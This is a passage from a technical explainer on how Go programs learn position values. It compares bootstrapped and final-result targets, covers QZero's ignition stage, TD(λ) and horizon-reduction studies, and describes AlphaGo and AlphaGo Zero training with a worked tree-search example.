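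A mixed-up perspective is harder to spot because it may affect only one colour. The simulator calculates the score for Black, so the program must reverse its sign when White makes the final move. Otherwise, White is rewarded for losing whenever White's pass ends the game, and in the endgame it would pass instead of taking the winning point. Typically, one colour plays sensibly while the other helps it win. Similar mistakes are leaving the old player's colour in the input for the next position and deleting passes from the stored games, which leaves two successive records belonging to the same player.

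The update must count the value of a finished position as zero. Liu and Wang do this by multiplying the next position's value by (1 − d), where d is 1 if the game has ended and 0 otherwise. Anderson and colleagues also need the values of finished positions to stay at zero, which a table can ensure by starting them at zero. A network with random weights will give a finished board some other value, so the program has to exclude that value explicitly.

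Without that factor, QZero's values could grow without limit. Suppose White has won by half a point and both players can only pass. The network's input doesn't include passes, so the board looks the same before and after the game ends. White's value would have to be 5.35 minus Black's, and Black's would have to be −5.35 minus White's. Together, these make White's value equal to itself plus 10.70, which is impossible, so every round of updates pushes it higher. The error shows up as values that exceed the possible rewards, first in the last few moves and then in earlier ones. Games stopped at the 722-move limit also need d = 1.

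The target must also ignore illegal replies. The network never trains on their values, so they can be anything, and one falsely high value makes the opponent's position look better than it is. Large exponentials cause a more obvious failure. At α = 0.081, exp(Q/α) is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic once Q passes about 7.2, roughly the value of a certain win by 11.5 points. The usual fix is to subtract the highest Q value before taking exponentials and add it back afterwards.

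Training error can be low even when the equation isn't working. In each of Liu and Wang's three failed starts, the network gave identical outputs and the error stayed low. This can happen because a constant output can satisfy the equation almost everywhere. If every move has the same value c and every position has n legal moves, the target is −c − α log n, which equals the output when c = −½ α log n, or about −0.24 for 362 moves. A network stuck at that value satisfies the equation at every move except the last one of each game, which is the only record with a reward and so the only one that shows who won. These final moves are too small a share of the data to raise the average error much.

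## Choosing what the value function learns from: final results or its own estimates

QZero's failed starts show the risk of training a network on its own estimates. In QZero's main training, every target except the one for the last move of each game comes from its own network. AlphaGo Zero instead used the game's final result as the target for every move, which keeps the network's errors out of the targets but makes the targets much noisier.

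### What a single result is worth

If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an evenly balanced position has a value of 0. No game ends in 0, so every outcome target for that position is off by 1. These errors average out slowly. After 100 independent games, the average is typically still off by 0.1, or five percentage points in the chance of winning. Go positions past the opening hardly ever repeat, so the network has to average across positions that merely look alike.

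The results are not independent either, because all 250 positions in a 250-move game share one result. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), having so few independent results can slow AlphaZero's learning. Its search produces a new policy target at every move, but each game provides only one result to use as a value target. A network can also memorise which game a position came from instead of evaluating the position, as AlphaGo's value network did at first.

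Outcome targets also do little to solve the credit assignment problem, because one late blunder gives all of a player's good moves a losing target. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess program of that name, explains that with bootstrapped targets only the blunder gets a large error, because the evaluation changes suddenly there.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the classic argument for bootstrapping. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time, so its value is −0.8. In a new game, an unfamiliar position leads to this bad one, but the player wins anyway. The outcome target for the unfamiliar position is +1. The bootstrapped target is −0.8, which is the better guess because the win depended on what happened later. Both methods would eventually learn the right value, but bootstrapping should need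 fewer games.

The example assumes that the −0.8 is correct, but Sutton describes a case where bootstrapping fails even when the estimate is correct. In his case, the bad position usually leads to a loss, but always to a win when it follows the unfamiliar one. The final result is then a better target than the estimate. This cannot happen if the description of a position includes everything that affects the outcome, but QZero's input leaves out whether the opponent has just passed. A network can also confuse two positions that look alike but play out differently.

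### Whose value the program learns

Outcome targets measure the value of a move given how the players went on to play, and more games only reduce the noise in that measurement. In the small endgame from the first section, Black's pass is worth −1 against perfect play. If White fails to punish it one time in ten, the results average −0.8, however many games the program plays.

With a bootstrapped target that uses the maximum, the program can learn the value of better play than its games contain. Once it has learned that White wins by taking the last point, Black's pass gets a target of −1, even if White passed in the recorded game. QZero's soft average has nearly the same effect, because its low temperature keeps it very close to the maximum.

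The choice of target matters when a program learns from old games. A stored result reflects how an earlier, weaker version finished the game, and it never changes, but the program can recompute a bootstrapped target from its current estimates each time it uses the record.

The maximum is essential here because programs that bootstrap from the moves actually played, as most early ones did, still learn what positions are worth given those players' habits. Schraudolph and colleagues saw this when they trained a Go network against the program Wally instead of against itself. It learned at a similar rate to the self-play network at first, then pulled ahead. After about 2,000 games, it had adapted too closely to Wally and began to do worse against another program, The Many Faces of Go. Training for another 1,000 games against Many Faces reversed the decline, at least against that program.

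### How a result travels back through a game

With bootstrapping, the result of a game takes many updates to affect the values of opening moves. Suppose a game lasts 250 moves, all values start at zero in a table, and each position has only one legal move. In the first pass through the record, only move 250 has a target that depends on the result. If that move won the game, its value becomes +1. In the second pass, the value of move 249 becomes −1, because the player who made it lost. The result first affects the value of move 1 in the 250th pass.

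Targets that look further ahead shorten the trip:

| Target | Moves the result reaches in one pass | Passes needed to reach move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Next position | 1 | 250 |
| Position 10 moves later | 10 | 25 |
| Position 64 moves later | 64 | 4 |
| Final result | 250 | 1 |

When players have a choice of moves, taking the maximum can delay a result from reaching earlier moves. Suppose White's last move won, so Black's move before it gets a target of −1. Black's other moves in that position still have values of zero, so the maximum is zero, and White's previous move gets a target of zero too. That move gets credit for the win only after the program has learned that Black's alternatives also lose. This is the right way to treat the evidence, since one win does not prove that White's position was winning, but it means the program learns little about the opening from a single game.

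QZero adds another delay by taking its targets from a *target network*, a slowly updated copy of the main one. Late in training, the copy moved 0.1% of the way towards the main network at each step, so a change took about 1,000 steps to show up in the targets. Even if the main network matched every target immediately, a result would need about 250,000 steps to travel back through 250 moves, or about 50,000 with the faster setting used early in the run. Generalisation should shorten this, because learning about one position also changes the values of similar ones.

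Sutton points out that a program can avoid most of the delay by updating the moves of a finished game from last to first, using each new value to update the move before it. Training repeatedly on the same records also helps, because each pass carries the result one step further back.

### Mixing results and estimates

A program can also combine the two. An *n-step* target follows the recorded game for n moves and then uses the network's estimate of the position it reaches. If the game has not ended by then, the target is

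(−1)ⁿ × max over a of Q(sₙ,a)

where sₙ is the position n moves later. The sign is positive when n is even, because the same player is then to move.

*TD(λ)*, which Sutton introduced, avoids having to choose a single n. (TD stands for temporal difference, the change in value from one position to the next.) It has several equivalent forms. For Go, the simplest works backwards from the end of the game. The last move gets the result as its target, and each earlier move gets

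G = −[(1 − λ) max over a of Q(s′,a) + λG′]

where G′ is the target of the next recorded move. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary one-step bootstrapping, and setting it to 1 gives the final result. In between, the weight on the result shrinks by a factor of λ with each move. For the first move of a 250-move game, the result counts for about 8% of the target if λ is 0.99 and practically nothing if λ is 0.9.

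Sutton tested this on a random walk along a row of five positions. Each walk started in the middle and went left or right at random until it left the row, and the program had to predict the chance that it would leave on the right. Each training set had 10 walks, and Sutton averaged the errors over 100 sets. When the program trained on each set repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors. With one pass through each set, a λ of about 0.3 was best. Training on the final outcome (λ = 1) gave the largest errors in both cases.

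The program predicted worse when it trained on the true results because it had only ten walks, and outcome targets made its predictions fit the chance variation in those ten as closely as possible. Bootstrapping in effect estimates how often each position leads to its neighbours and calculates its predictions from those estimates.

Ota and colleagues found something similar on a 9 by 9 Go board when they measured the errors of different targets using an already trained network. Raising λ reduced the bias and increased the variance. The total error, squared bias plus variance, was lowest at a λ between 0 and 1, so they trained KLENT on such mixed targets.

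These longer targets are harder to use with old games. A 10-step target takes the next nine moves from the record, including any bad or random ones. If a program picks a random move 15% of the time, only about one in five stretches of ten moves contains no random choices. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon when training on stored data can remove information the program needs to identify the best policy. One-step targets are slower but do not depend on how well the old players continued.

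### What the early programs showed

Sutton credits Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program with the first well-known use of this idea. The program adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next. TD-Gammon later used the same idea to train a neural network.

Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon's value estimates were off by a tenth of a point or more, which should have been too much for master-level decisions. But a player chooses between positions one move apart, and these look much alike. The network misjudged them by about the same amount, so it usually ranked them correctly. Go programs also choose between similar positions, so an error that affects every move equally doesn't change which move they pick.

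The dice also helped by ensuring that even random games eventually finished. Tesauro warned that without dice, two random players might cycle through the same positions and never produce a result to learn from. He also doubted that Go would be as easy to start learning. TD-Gammon first learned simple rules, such as that exposed pieces are bad, which were already enough to beat human beginners. In Go, the value of a stone depends much more on the stones around it.

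Schraudolph and colleagues trained their Go network to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game, which gave it more to learn from than a single result per game. They used pure one-step bootstrapping (λ = 0), partly because mixed targets were inefficient with so many outputs. They note that Tesauro had also found λ = 0 best. Their networks seemed better in the opening than later in the game, which suggests that information from final results did reach the opening positions on a 9 by 9 board.

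Learning one value function for the whole game was still difficult. *Temporal difference search* (Silver, 2012) retrained the values during play instead of trying to cover every Go position. The program played itself for a few seconds from the current position to learn the values of positions it might soon reach. This greatly improved its evaluations, but the program had to learn again at each move.

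### Park's case against one-step Q-learning

The modern argument against bootstrapping in long games comes from *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a 2025 post by the reinforcement learning researcher Seohong Park. He says that current versions of Q-learning do not scale well to problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. A Go game easily exceeds that number. Park points out that in most successful machine learning, the targets are either correct or at least do not pass on their errors. In Q-learning, each estimate inherits the errors of the next one and adds its own, so the bias grows with the length of the task.

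Park also notes that AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero do not bootstrap their values in board games. He asks readers whether one-step Q-learning on stored data has produced any real-world success on a similar scale, and offers to update the post if so.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained several standard learning methods on up to a billion recorded steps in simulated robotics, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The four tasks were moving cubes, guiding a humanoid through a giant maze, and solving two sizes of a puzzle with a robot arm. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger did not fix the problem. Looking several steps ahead to set each target helped on many tasks, with the network and the rest of the training method unchanged.

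A simpler experiment isolates the effect of the horizon. Park and colleagues compared one-step and 64-step Q-learning on "combination locks", which are rows of 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, the player chooses between two actions. The right action leads to the next position and the wrong one leads back to the start. The player loses one point per step until reaching the end, so the program has to memorise the whole combination. On the longest lock, 64-step targets reduce the number of successive backups from 4,096 to 64.

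The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the true ones, and their error grew with distance from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate and a slower target network made little or no difference. As in QZero's failed starts, the problem did not show up in the training error.

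There are good reasons to doubt that Go would behave the same way. The order of positions in the lock is random, so what the program learns about one position doesn't help it evaluate the neighbouring ones, whereas Go positions share many patterns. Park and colleagues also trained on fixed data, while a self-play program that overrates a move will tend to play it, which gives its opponent a chance to show why it is bad. Finally, the lock has only one player, so an error that makes positions look too good never changes sign.

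QZero partly answers Park's question. It used one-step targets and a large store of old moves, and reached strong amateur level in games far longer than 100 moves. Liu and Wang present this result as evidence against the belief that biased targets rule this method out for complex problems. But they did not train a version with 10-step or mixed targets, so accumulated errors could still have made QZero much weaker or slower to train.

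### Starting from outcomes

QZero needed real game results to start training. Liu and Wang first tried bootstrapped targets alone, but all three attempts collapsed to identical outputs. They then added an ignition stage, in which every move gets a target of +5 if its player went on to win and −5 otherwise. Training started in all three attempts with this stage.

Outcome targets might help because they put the game's result in every training record. If the network learns from its own estimates and random games run to the 722-move limit, only about two of the 1,536 records in a training batch contain any information about who won. With a typical final reward of about 7, a network that gives every move a value near zero then has an average squared error of only about 7² ÷ 722, or 0.07. With outcome targets, the same network has an error of 25, which it can reduce only by finding differences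 between winning and losing positions.

During ignition, QZero learns values for very weak play, but these are still useful because even in random play, the side with more safe territory near the end usually wins. Once the network has learned this, bootstrapping can improve the values of earlier moves. Ignition is equivalent to starting with λ = 1 and then switching to 0. In 1995, Tesauro had proposed a more gradual version, which starts with a large λ and lowers it during training.

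Six runs are weak evidence, however. If ignition made no difference and three of the six runs were going to start anyway, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that they were exactly the three with ignition. The success rates are even less certain. A method that works 40% of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and one that works 60% of the time has the same chance of failing three times in a row.

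The three attempts without ignition also came first, when Liu and Wang were still changing other settings often, so some other improvement could have helped prevent the collapse in later runs. They call ignition "both effective and essential", but the experiment supports only the claim that it is effective, and only for setups close to theirs. They did not report trying to prevent the collapse with a different learning rate, network or value of λ instead. Their list of settings also omits how long ignition lasted, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know.

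### One-step learning against AlphaZero

A September 2026 study by Boige and colleagues shows that bootstrapping can start without ignition, at least in smaller games. They trained networks using only the estimated value of the best next position as the target, a method called approximate value iteration. They chose Connect Four and 7 by 7 Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, because perfect solvers exist for both. This let them compare the networks' values with the true ones, which is impossible in full-size Go.

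The program played itself, choosing a random move 30% of the time and otherwise the one with the highest value. It stored each position with its target in a buffer of a million entries. For comparison, Boige and colleagues trained AlphaZero with the same main network and the same number of positions and updates. Its value targets were final results, and its search used between 32 and 512 simulations per move. They ran value iteration 20 times on each game and each version of AlphaZero five times.

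None of the 20 runs diverged on either game, although in theory training can diverge when it combines a neural network, bootstrapping and data from other policies (the "deadly triad"). The values improved smoothly and ended up more accurate than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations.

The final programs then played each other, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The one-step program looked only at the position after each legal move.

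| Game | Average score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | Evaluations per move, one-step program | Evaluations per move, AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | −0.09 ± 0.04 | At most 7 | 512 |
| Hex, 7 by 7 | +0.38 ± 0.09 | At most 49 | 512 |

It lost narrowly at Connect Four and won clearly at Hex. Hex has no draws, so its score of +0.38 means it won about 69% of the games. Training on Connect Four took about two hours, compared with two days for AlphaZero with 512 simulations, though the machines varied.

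To test the values separately from the program's method of choosing moves, Boige and colleagues used them in AlphaZero's search in place of AlphaZero's own values. With the same policy and number of simulations, AlphaZero then made fewer mistakes against the perfect solvers.

The larger games, Othello and 9 by 9 Go, were harder. The one-step program played them against MiniZero, a published version of AlphaZero that used 200 simulations per move. It improved steadily but remained weaker than MiniZero in both games. Replacing MiniZero's values with the one-step program's again made MiniZero stronger, so the one-step program's weakness in these games was at least partly in how it chose moves. It looked at every legal move once and could not examine promising ones further.

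The two programs differed in other ways, so their results do not show that bootstrapped targets are better than outcome targets in general. AlphaZero chose its training moves by search, while value iteration chose them using its value estimates, so they learned from different positions. AlphaZero's network also had to learn a policy.

The measure of accuracy also favours value iteration, because it compares predictions with solvers' values for perfect play. Final results instead reflect the deliberately varied moves of AlphaZero's training games, so a network could predict them perfectly and still disagree with the solvers' values. A fairer test would train two networks on the same games and change only the targets.

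Still, AlphaZero has produced inaccurate values before. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked every legal position in a much simpler game. AlphaZero soon learned to play it optimally, yet its network sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a winning position. In one case, it did so while recommending the winning move.

Some AlphaZero variants already replace the final result as the value function's training target. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, uses the search's value estimate for the current position. This target is less noisy but requires a search at every training move, which value iteration avoids.

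The results also suggest that ignition is less likely to be a general requirement, but value iteration had several advantages over QZero. Games on the two smaller boards last at most 42 and 49 moves, so a larger share of positions are near a result. The program also tries every legal move in the simulator before setting a target. If one wins immediately, the target is +1 even if the program then plays another move, whereas QZero learns about a winning move only after playing it. The networks for Connect Four and Hex also used layer normalisation, which keeps their internal signals at a steady scale, while Liu and Wang had removed all such layers from QZero. Any of these differences could explain why value iteration started on its own when QZero did not.

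### When errors cancel and when they add up

Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may keep the errors under control. Taking a maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. If ten moves are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.02, the highest estimate will be about 0.03 too high on average. In a single-player game, each backup passes that excess on and adds more.

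Suppose every backup adds 0.02 in favour of the player to move. With a single player, the error after 250 backups is 250 × 0.02 = 5, far more than the difference between winning and losing. In a two-player game, the next position's value changes sign. Writing eₖ for the error k moves from the end,

eₖ = 0.02 − eₖ₋₁

The error starts at 0.02, falls to 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, and keeps alternating between these two values, so it never exceeds 0.02, however long the game lasts.

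Independent random errors do not cancel in this way. Changing the sign of such an error makes no difference, because it was equally likely to be positive or negative. If each backup adds one, the typical total grows with the square root of the number of moves, and √250 × 0.02 is about 0.32. That is much less than 5, but it still equals 16 percentage points in the chance of winning.

An error that always favours the same colour is worse. Suppose the network values a dead black group as if it were alive, and each backup adds an error of 0.02 in Black's favour. From the point of view of the player to move, this error is positive on Black's turns and negative on White's. The minus sign in the backup therefore makes the errors add up instead of cancelling.

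| New error at each backup | One player, after 250 backups | Two players, after 250 backups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 in favour of the player to move | 5 | At most 0.02 |
| Independent and random, typical size 0.02 | About 0.32 | About 0.32 |
| 0.02 always in favour of Black | Does not apply | 5 |

An error of 5 would not persist in practice on a scale from −1 to +1, because real results correct the values near the end of the game and similar positions share the same weights. But the calculation shows that taking turns reduces the general overestimation that a maximum produces, as long as both players have about the same number of good moves. If one side's positions each add an error of 0.02 and the other's only 0.01, the difference builds up to 1.25 over 250 moves. Taking turns does not correct a lasting error about who owns a group.

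The cancellation is still a hypothesis, which Boige and colleagues did not test. They could use their solvers to measure the sign and size of the network's errors at each distance from the end, a measurement Park and colleagues made for the lock. If the hypothesis is right, errors in favour of the player to move should stay roughly constant as positions get closer to the opening.

Full-size Go has no solver to check against, but the builder of a Go program can check the network's estimates with extra games. The program plays on many times from the same position, choosing moves as it does in training, and the builder compares the average result with the network's estimate. Repeating this for positions 20, 100 and 200 moves from the end would show whether the estimates get worse further back. With 100 games per position, the average is still uncertain by up to about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to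 +1, so detecting small errors takes many positions. The check would miss mistakes that the program also makes in the extra games, such as never trying to capture a dead group.

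## Learning with search: AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate the value of positions from the final results of games, and they also relied on tree search. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind published in 2016 used search only to play, whereas AlphaGo Zero also learned from its searches.

### Training AlphaGo's networks

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo in three steps. They first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 online games. On positions held out from training, it predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system, and took 3 milliseconds per move. A second, much simpler policy used only small patterns of stones. It was right 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, fast enough for *rollouts*, the quick games to the end that earlier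 tree searches used to evaluate positions.

A network that imitates people learns to play likely moves, which are not always winning ones. In the second step, Silver and colleagues copied the policy network and improved the copy with a *policy gradient*. The copy played batches of 128 games. After each batch, they adjusted its weights for every move a that it had played, in the direction

z × ∇ log p(a|s)

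Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move, and ∇ log p(a|s) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The result z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. Every move in a won game therefore becomes more likely, even the bad ones, and every move in a lost game becomes less likely. Good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses, so they become more likely over many games. In a second round of training, Silver and colleagues subtracted the expected result from z, so that winning from a position the network was already expected to win counted for little, and this helped slightly.

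In each batch, the network played against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, from a pool that gained a new version every 500 batches. Always playing the latest version could have taught the network tricks that work only against that version. After 1.28 million games, the improved network beat the original more than 80% of the time. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

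The third step was to train a value network to predict the winner from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share a winner, so a large network can lower its training error by recognising the game, perhaps from an unusual corner, and recalling the result, without learning to evaluate the position.

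They fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking only one position from each. The human-trained policy played the opening moves up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one completely random legal move for variety, and the improved policy played both sides to the end. The training data included only the position just after the random move and the game's final result. Recognising a game no longer helped, because the data contained no other position from it. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

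The resulting network was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts by the improved policy, and used 15,000 times less computation. But generating its training data was inefficient, because each full game gave only one example.

### What each part added

During play, AlphaGo's search evaluated each new position as the average of the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout.

The policy trained to imitate people worked better for suggesting moves to the search than the improved policy, even though the improved policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a range of promising moves, while policy gradient training concentrates on a single best move. A search needs alternatives to compare. The value network, however, was better when it learned from the improved policy's games. The improved policy therefore contributed only this training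 data to the finished program.

Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution to AlphaGo by holding a tournament, with 5 seconds per move, between versions with parts missing. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version of AlphaGo | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
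| No value network | Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| No rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No policy network | No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| Value network only | No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Policy network, no search | Yes | No | No | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | No | No | Yes | 1457 |

(The three searching versions without the policy network used a simpler, pattern-based policy to suggest moves.)

The last two rows show that search was not enough by itself. A program that searched using only rollouts and simple patterns was slightly weaker than the policy network choosing moves without search. Adding the policy network to that search raised the program's rating by 959 points.

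Removing the rollouts weakened the program more than removing the value network, but the full program beat both reduced versions in at least 95% of games. Silver and colleagues think the two evaluations complement each other. The value network estimates the result if strong players finished the game, while a rollout plays the game out to an exact score, but with weak moves.

### AlphaGo Zero's search

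The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had already changed one part of this training. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with search, and its builders repeated the process several times. In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained the policy on the results of searches too. They also dropped the rollouts and replaced the separate networks with a single network that has two outputs,

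(p, v) = f(s)

where p gives each move a probability and v estimates the result for the player to move.

For each move in its tree, the search stores a visit count N, an average value Q and the network's probability P, called the *prior*. In each round, or *simulation*, it follows the moves with the highest scores, which come from a formula called PUCT:

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

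The sum adds up the visits to all moves b from that position. The second term is a bonus for exploring, and the constant c sets its size. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), a set of flashcards on Eric Jang's lecture, explains that the numerator grows with the square root of the total visits, while the denominator grows in direct proportion to the visits to that one move. So the prior largely decides which moves the search tries first, and the average value dominates as visits build up.

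When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The network's move probabilities become the priors for the moves from that position, and the search passes its value back up the path, changing the sign at each turn. If the game has ended, the search uses the real result instead of the network's value. In match games the program plays the most visited move rather than the one with the highest average value, because a single overestimate can give a rarely visited move a high average.

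### One search by hand

Suppose a player is choosing between three moves. Move A captures two stones but lets the opponent trap a larger group. Move B saves that group, and move C opens play in another corner. The network tends to give captures high priors, and it assigns 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C. The table shows eight simulations with c = 1 and all values from the choosing player's perspective. Unvisited moves start with an average value of zero.

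| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.22 | B | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.24 | B | +0.3 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.26 | B | +0.3 |

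In the first simulation, A and B tie because the total number of visits is zero, and the prior breaks the tie in favour of A. The network evaluates the position after the capture as slightly good, at 0.2. The second simulation follows A again and goes one move deeper, to the reply that traps the group. The network evaluates that position at −0.6, so A's average drops to (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2. In the third simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.6 × √2/3 = 0.08 and B scores 0.3 × √2 = 0.42, so the search chooses B. For simplicity, every visit to B returns the same value.

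After eight simulations, B has six visits, A has two and C has none. The program plays B, although its network rated A twice as highly. This required no improvement in the network, only an evaluation of the position after the reply to A, where the problem was already visible.

A's average of −0.2 is too optimistic, since the trap makes the move worth about −0.6. Plaat notes that traditional chess programs pass back the value of the opponent's best reply, whereas MCTS takes an average. This average gets closer to the right value as more simulations follow that reply. Meanwhile, C's bonus keeps growing, and if A and B keep returning the same values, the search tries C on the seventeenth simulation.

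Theory also supports treating visit counts as an improved policy. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) interprets them as an approximate solution to a simpler problem, finding the policy that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds that the exact solution is essentially the policy that would give every move the same score. In the example, that policy is about 25% A, 69% B and 6% C, while the visit counts give 25%, 75% and 0%.

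The two agree when the search runs very many simulations. When it runs only a few, the exact solution may be the better target, since it does not rule out a move just because the search never tried it.

### Turning searches into training targets

For each position in its self-play games, AlphaGo Zero stored the search's move probabilities, π, and the final result for the player to move, z. The probabilities come from the visit counts:

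π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

At a temperature τ of 1, the move probabilities are proportional to the visit counts, so the example gives 25% for A and 75% for B. At τ = 0.5, the counts are squared first, which changes the probabilities to 10% and 90%. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program sampled moves from these probabilities with τ = 1 so that its games would differ. After that, it played the most visited move.

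It also mixed noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. The noise can greatly raise the prior of a move with a low one, like C, so that the search examines it early. If the move is bad, the search will still find low values for it and shift to other moves.

Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value output towards the final result, and the second moves the policy output towards the search's probabilities. The third discourages large weights, which reduces overfitting. In the example, the second term is 1.03 at the start and would fall to 0.56 if the network learned to match the search's probabilities exactly. The network would then give B the highest probability before any search, and the next search from that position could use its simulations for something else.

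This is a form of *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and using the evaluation to improve it. Here the results of self-play games provide the evaluation, and the search produces the improved policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop in MuZero.

To protect the quality of its games, AlphaGo Zero used a new version of the network for self-play only if that version won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. An equally strong network would typically score within about 2.5 percentage points of 50%, so 55% was a fairly safe threshold.

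AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games and drew about 290 training examples from each, compared with one for AlphaGo's value network. This could have brought back the memorising problem. Training on only the latest 500,000 games should help prevent it, because new games keep replacing old ones. Using one network to predict both moves and results probably helps too. When Silver and colleagues trained this network on human games, with a low weight on the value error, its error in predicting results was only slightly higher on new games (0.185) than on the training games (0.177). AlphaGo's fix of taking one position per game was therefore effective but not the only option.

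### Why search makes learning easier

In his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang contrasts AlphaGo Zero's training with the policy gradient. Suppose two equally good versions of a program play 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 to 49, with only one of those wins due to a new and better move and the rest due to luck. A program that learns to copy the winner has to find that move among roughly 30,000, and nearly everything else it learns from those games is noise.

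Search avoids the problem of working out which moves earned the result. For each position in the game, including those on the losing side, it suggests a better move. The program then learns to predict these moves, which makes the task supervised learning with labels that keep improving. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings and forgetting that researchers had found in other self-play systems.

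If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a program that learns only from game results needs about 10,000 games with that move before the gain is twice the standard error. A search can compare the move with its alternatives in a single position, as long as the network's evaluations distinguish the resulting positions.

Still, policy gradients do work with enough games. AlphaGo's second training step used a policy gradient, and the improved network clearly beat the original. Jang also says that subtracting the expected result, as Silver and colleagues did, makes the method less noisy. His argument is about efficiency, and it applies less directly to Q-learning, which, like search, gives each move its own target. But a stored move in QZero trains only one of the 362 action values, and its target depends on the network's own estimate of the next position. A search gives targets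 for every move's probability at once, based on many positions further ahead.

Jang points out that Q-learning and MCTS are closely related. Both pass values back from later positions to earlier ones, but Q-learning does so along games the program has played, while MCTS uses continuations it has only simulated. MCTS therefore needs a model of the game, which is why Liu and Wang consider QZero the more general method.

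AlphaGo Zero's ratings are good evidence that the network learns what the search finds. After a longer run of 40 days, its network had a rating of 3,055 without search. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, had 1,517 without search, and the full AlphaGo system that beat the European champion Fan Hui had 3,144. Part of the gain over AlphaGo's policy network came from a larger and better-designed network. Search still helped greatly, raising AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185.

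### When the search is wrong

Search can make the policy worse when the network's evaluations are wrong. In the worked example, if the network's evaluation of the trap were wrong and A were the best move, the search would still favor B, and training would then shift the policy away from A. Jang calls the improvement from search a heuristic that works in practice. It is guaranteed only with unlimited simulations, and with few simulations the search may miss good moves by chance.

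He gives resignation as an example of how a working program can go wrong. If the program always resigns lost games early, its training data no longer includes finished positions, and it loses the ability to evaluate them. Errors in those evaluations then spread up the tree and spoil searches that start much earlier in the game. AlphaGo Zero resigned hopeless games to save time, but played 10% of its games to the end. Its builders used those games to check how often it would have resigned a game it could have won, and kept the rate below 5%.

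The same weakness affects the start of training, when the values are random and searching mostly wastes computation. At that stage, the value output mainly needs to learn from final results. As with bootstrapping, the values near the end of a game become reliable first, and searches that reach them can then improve the moves before them. Jang suggests speeding this up with random games on a small board. He found that about 50,000 random games on a 9 by 9 board teach a fairly good value function, much of which carries over to the full board. QZero's ignition stage has a similar purpose.

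A builder can test for these failures by playing the network with search against the same network without search. If the version with search does not win clearly, the search's move probabilities are poor training targets, and the value output is the first thing to check.

### Do human games help or hold a program back?

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0, under the same time limits as the match in Seoul. It had overtaken that version after 36 hours. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

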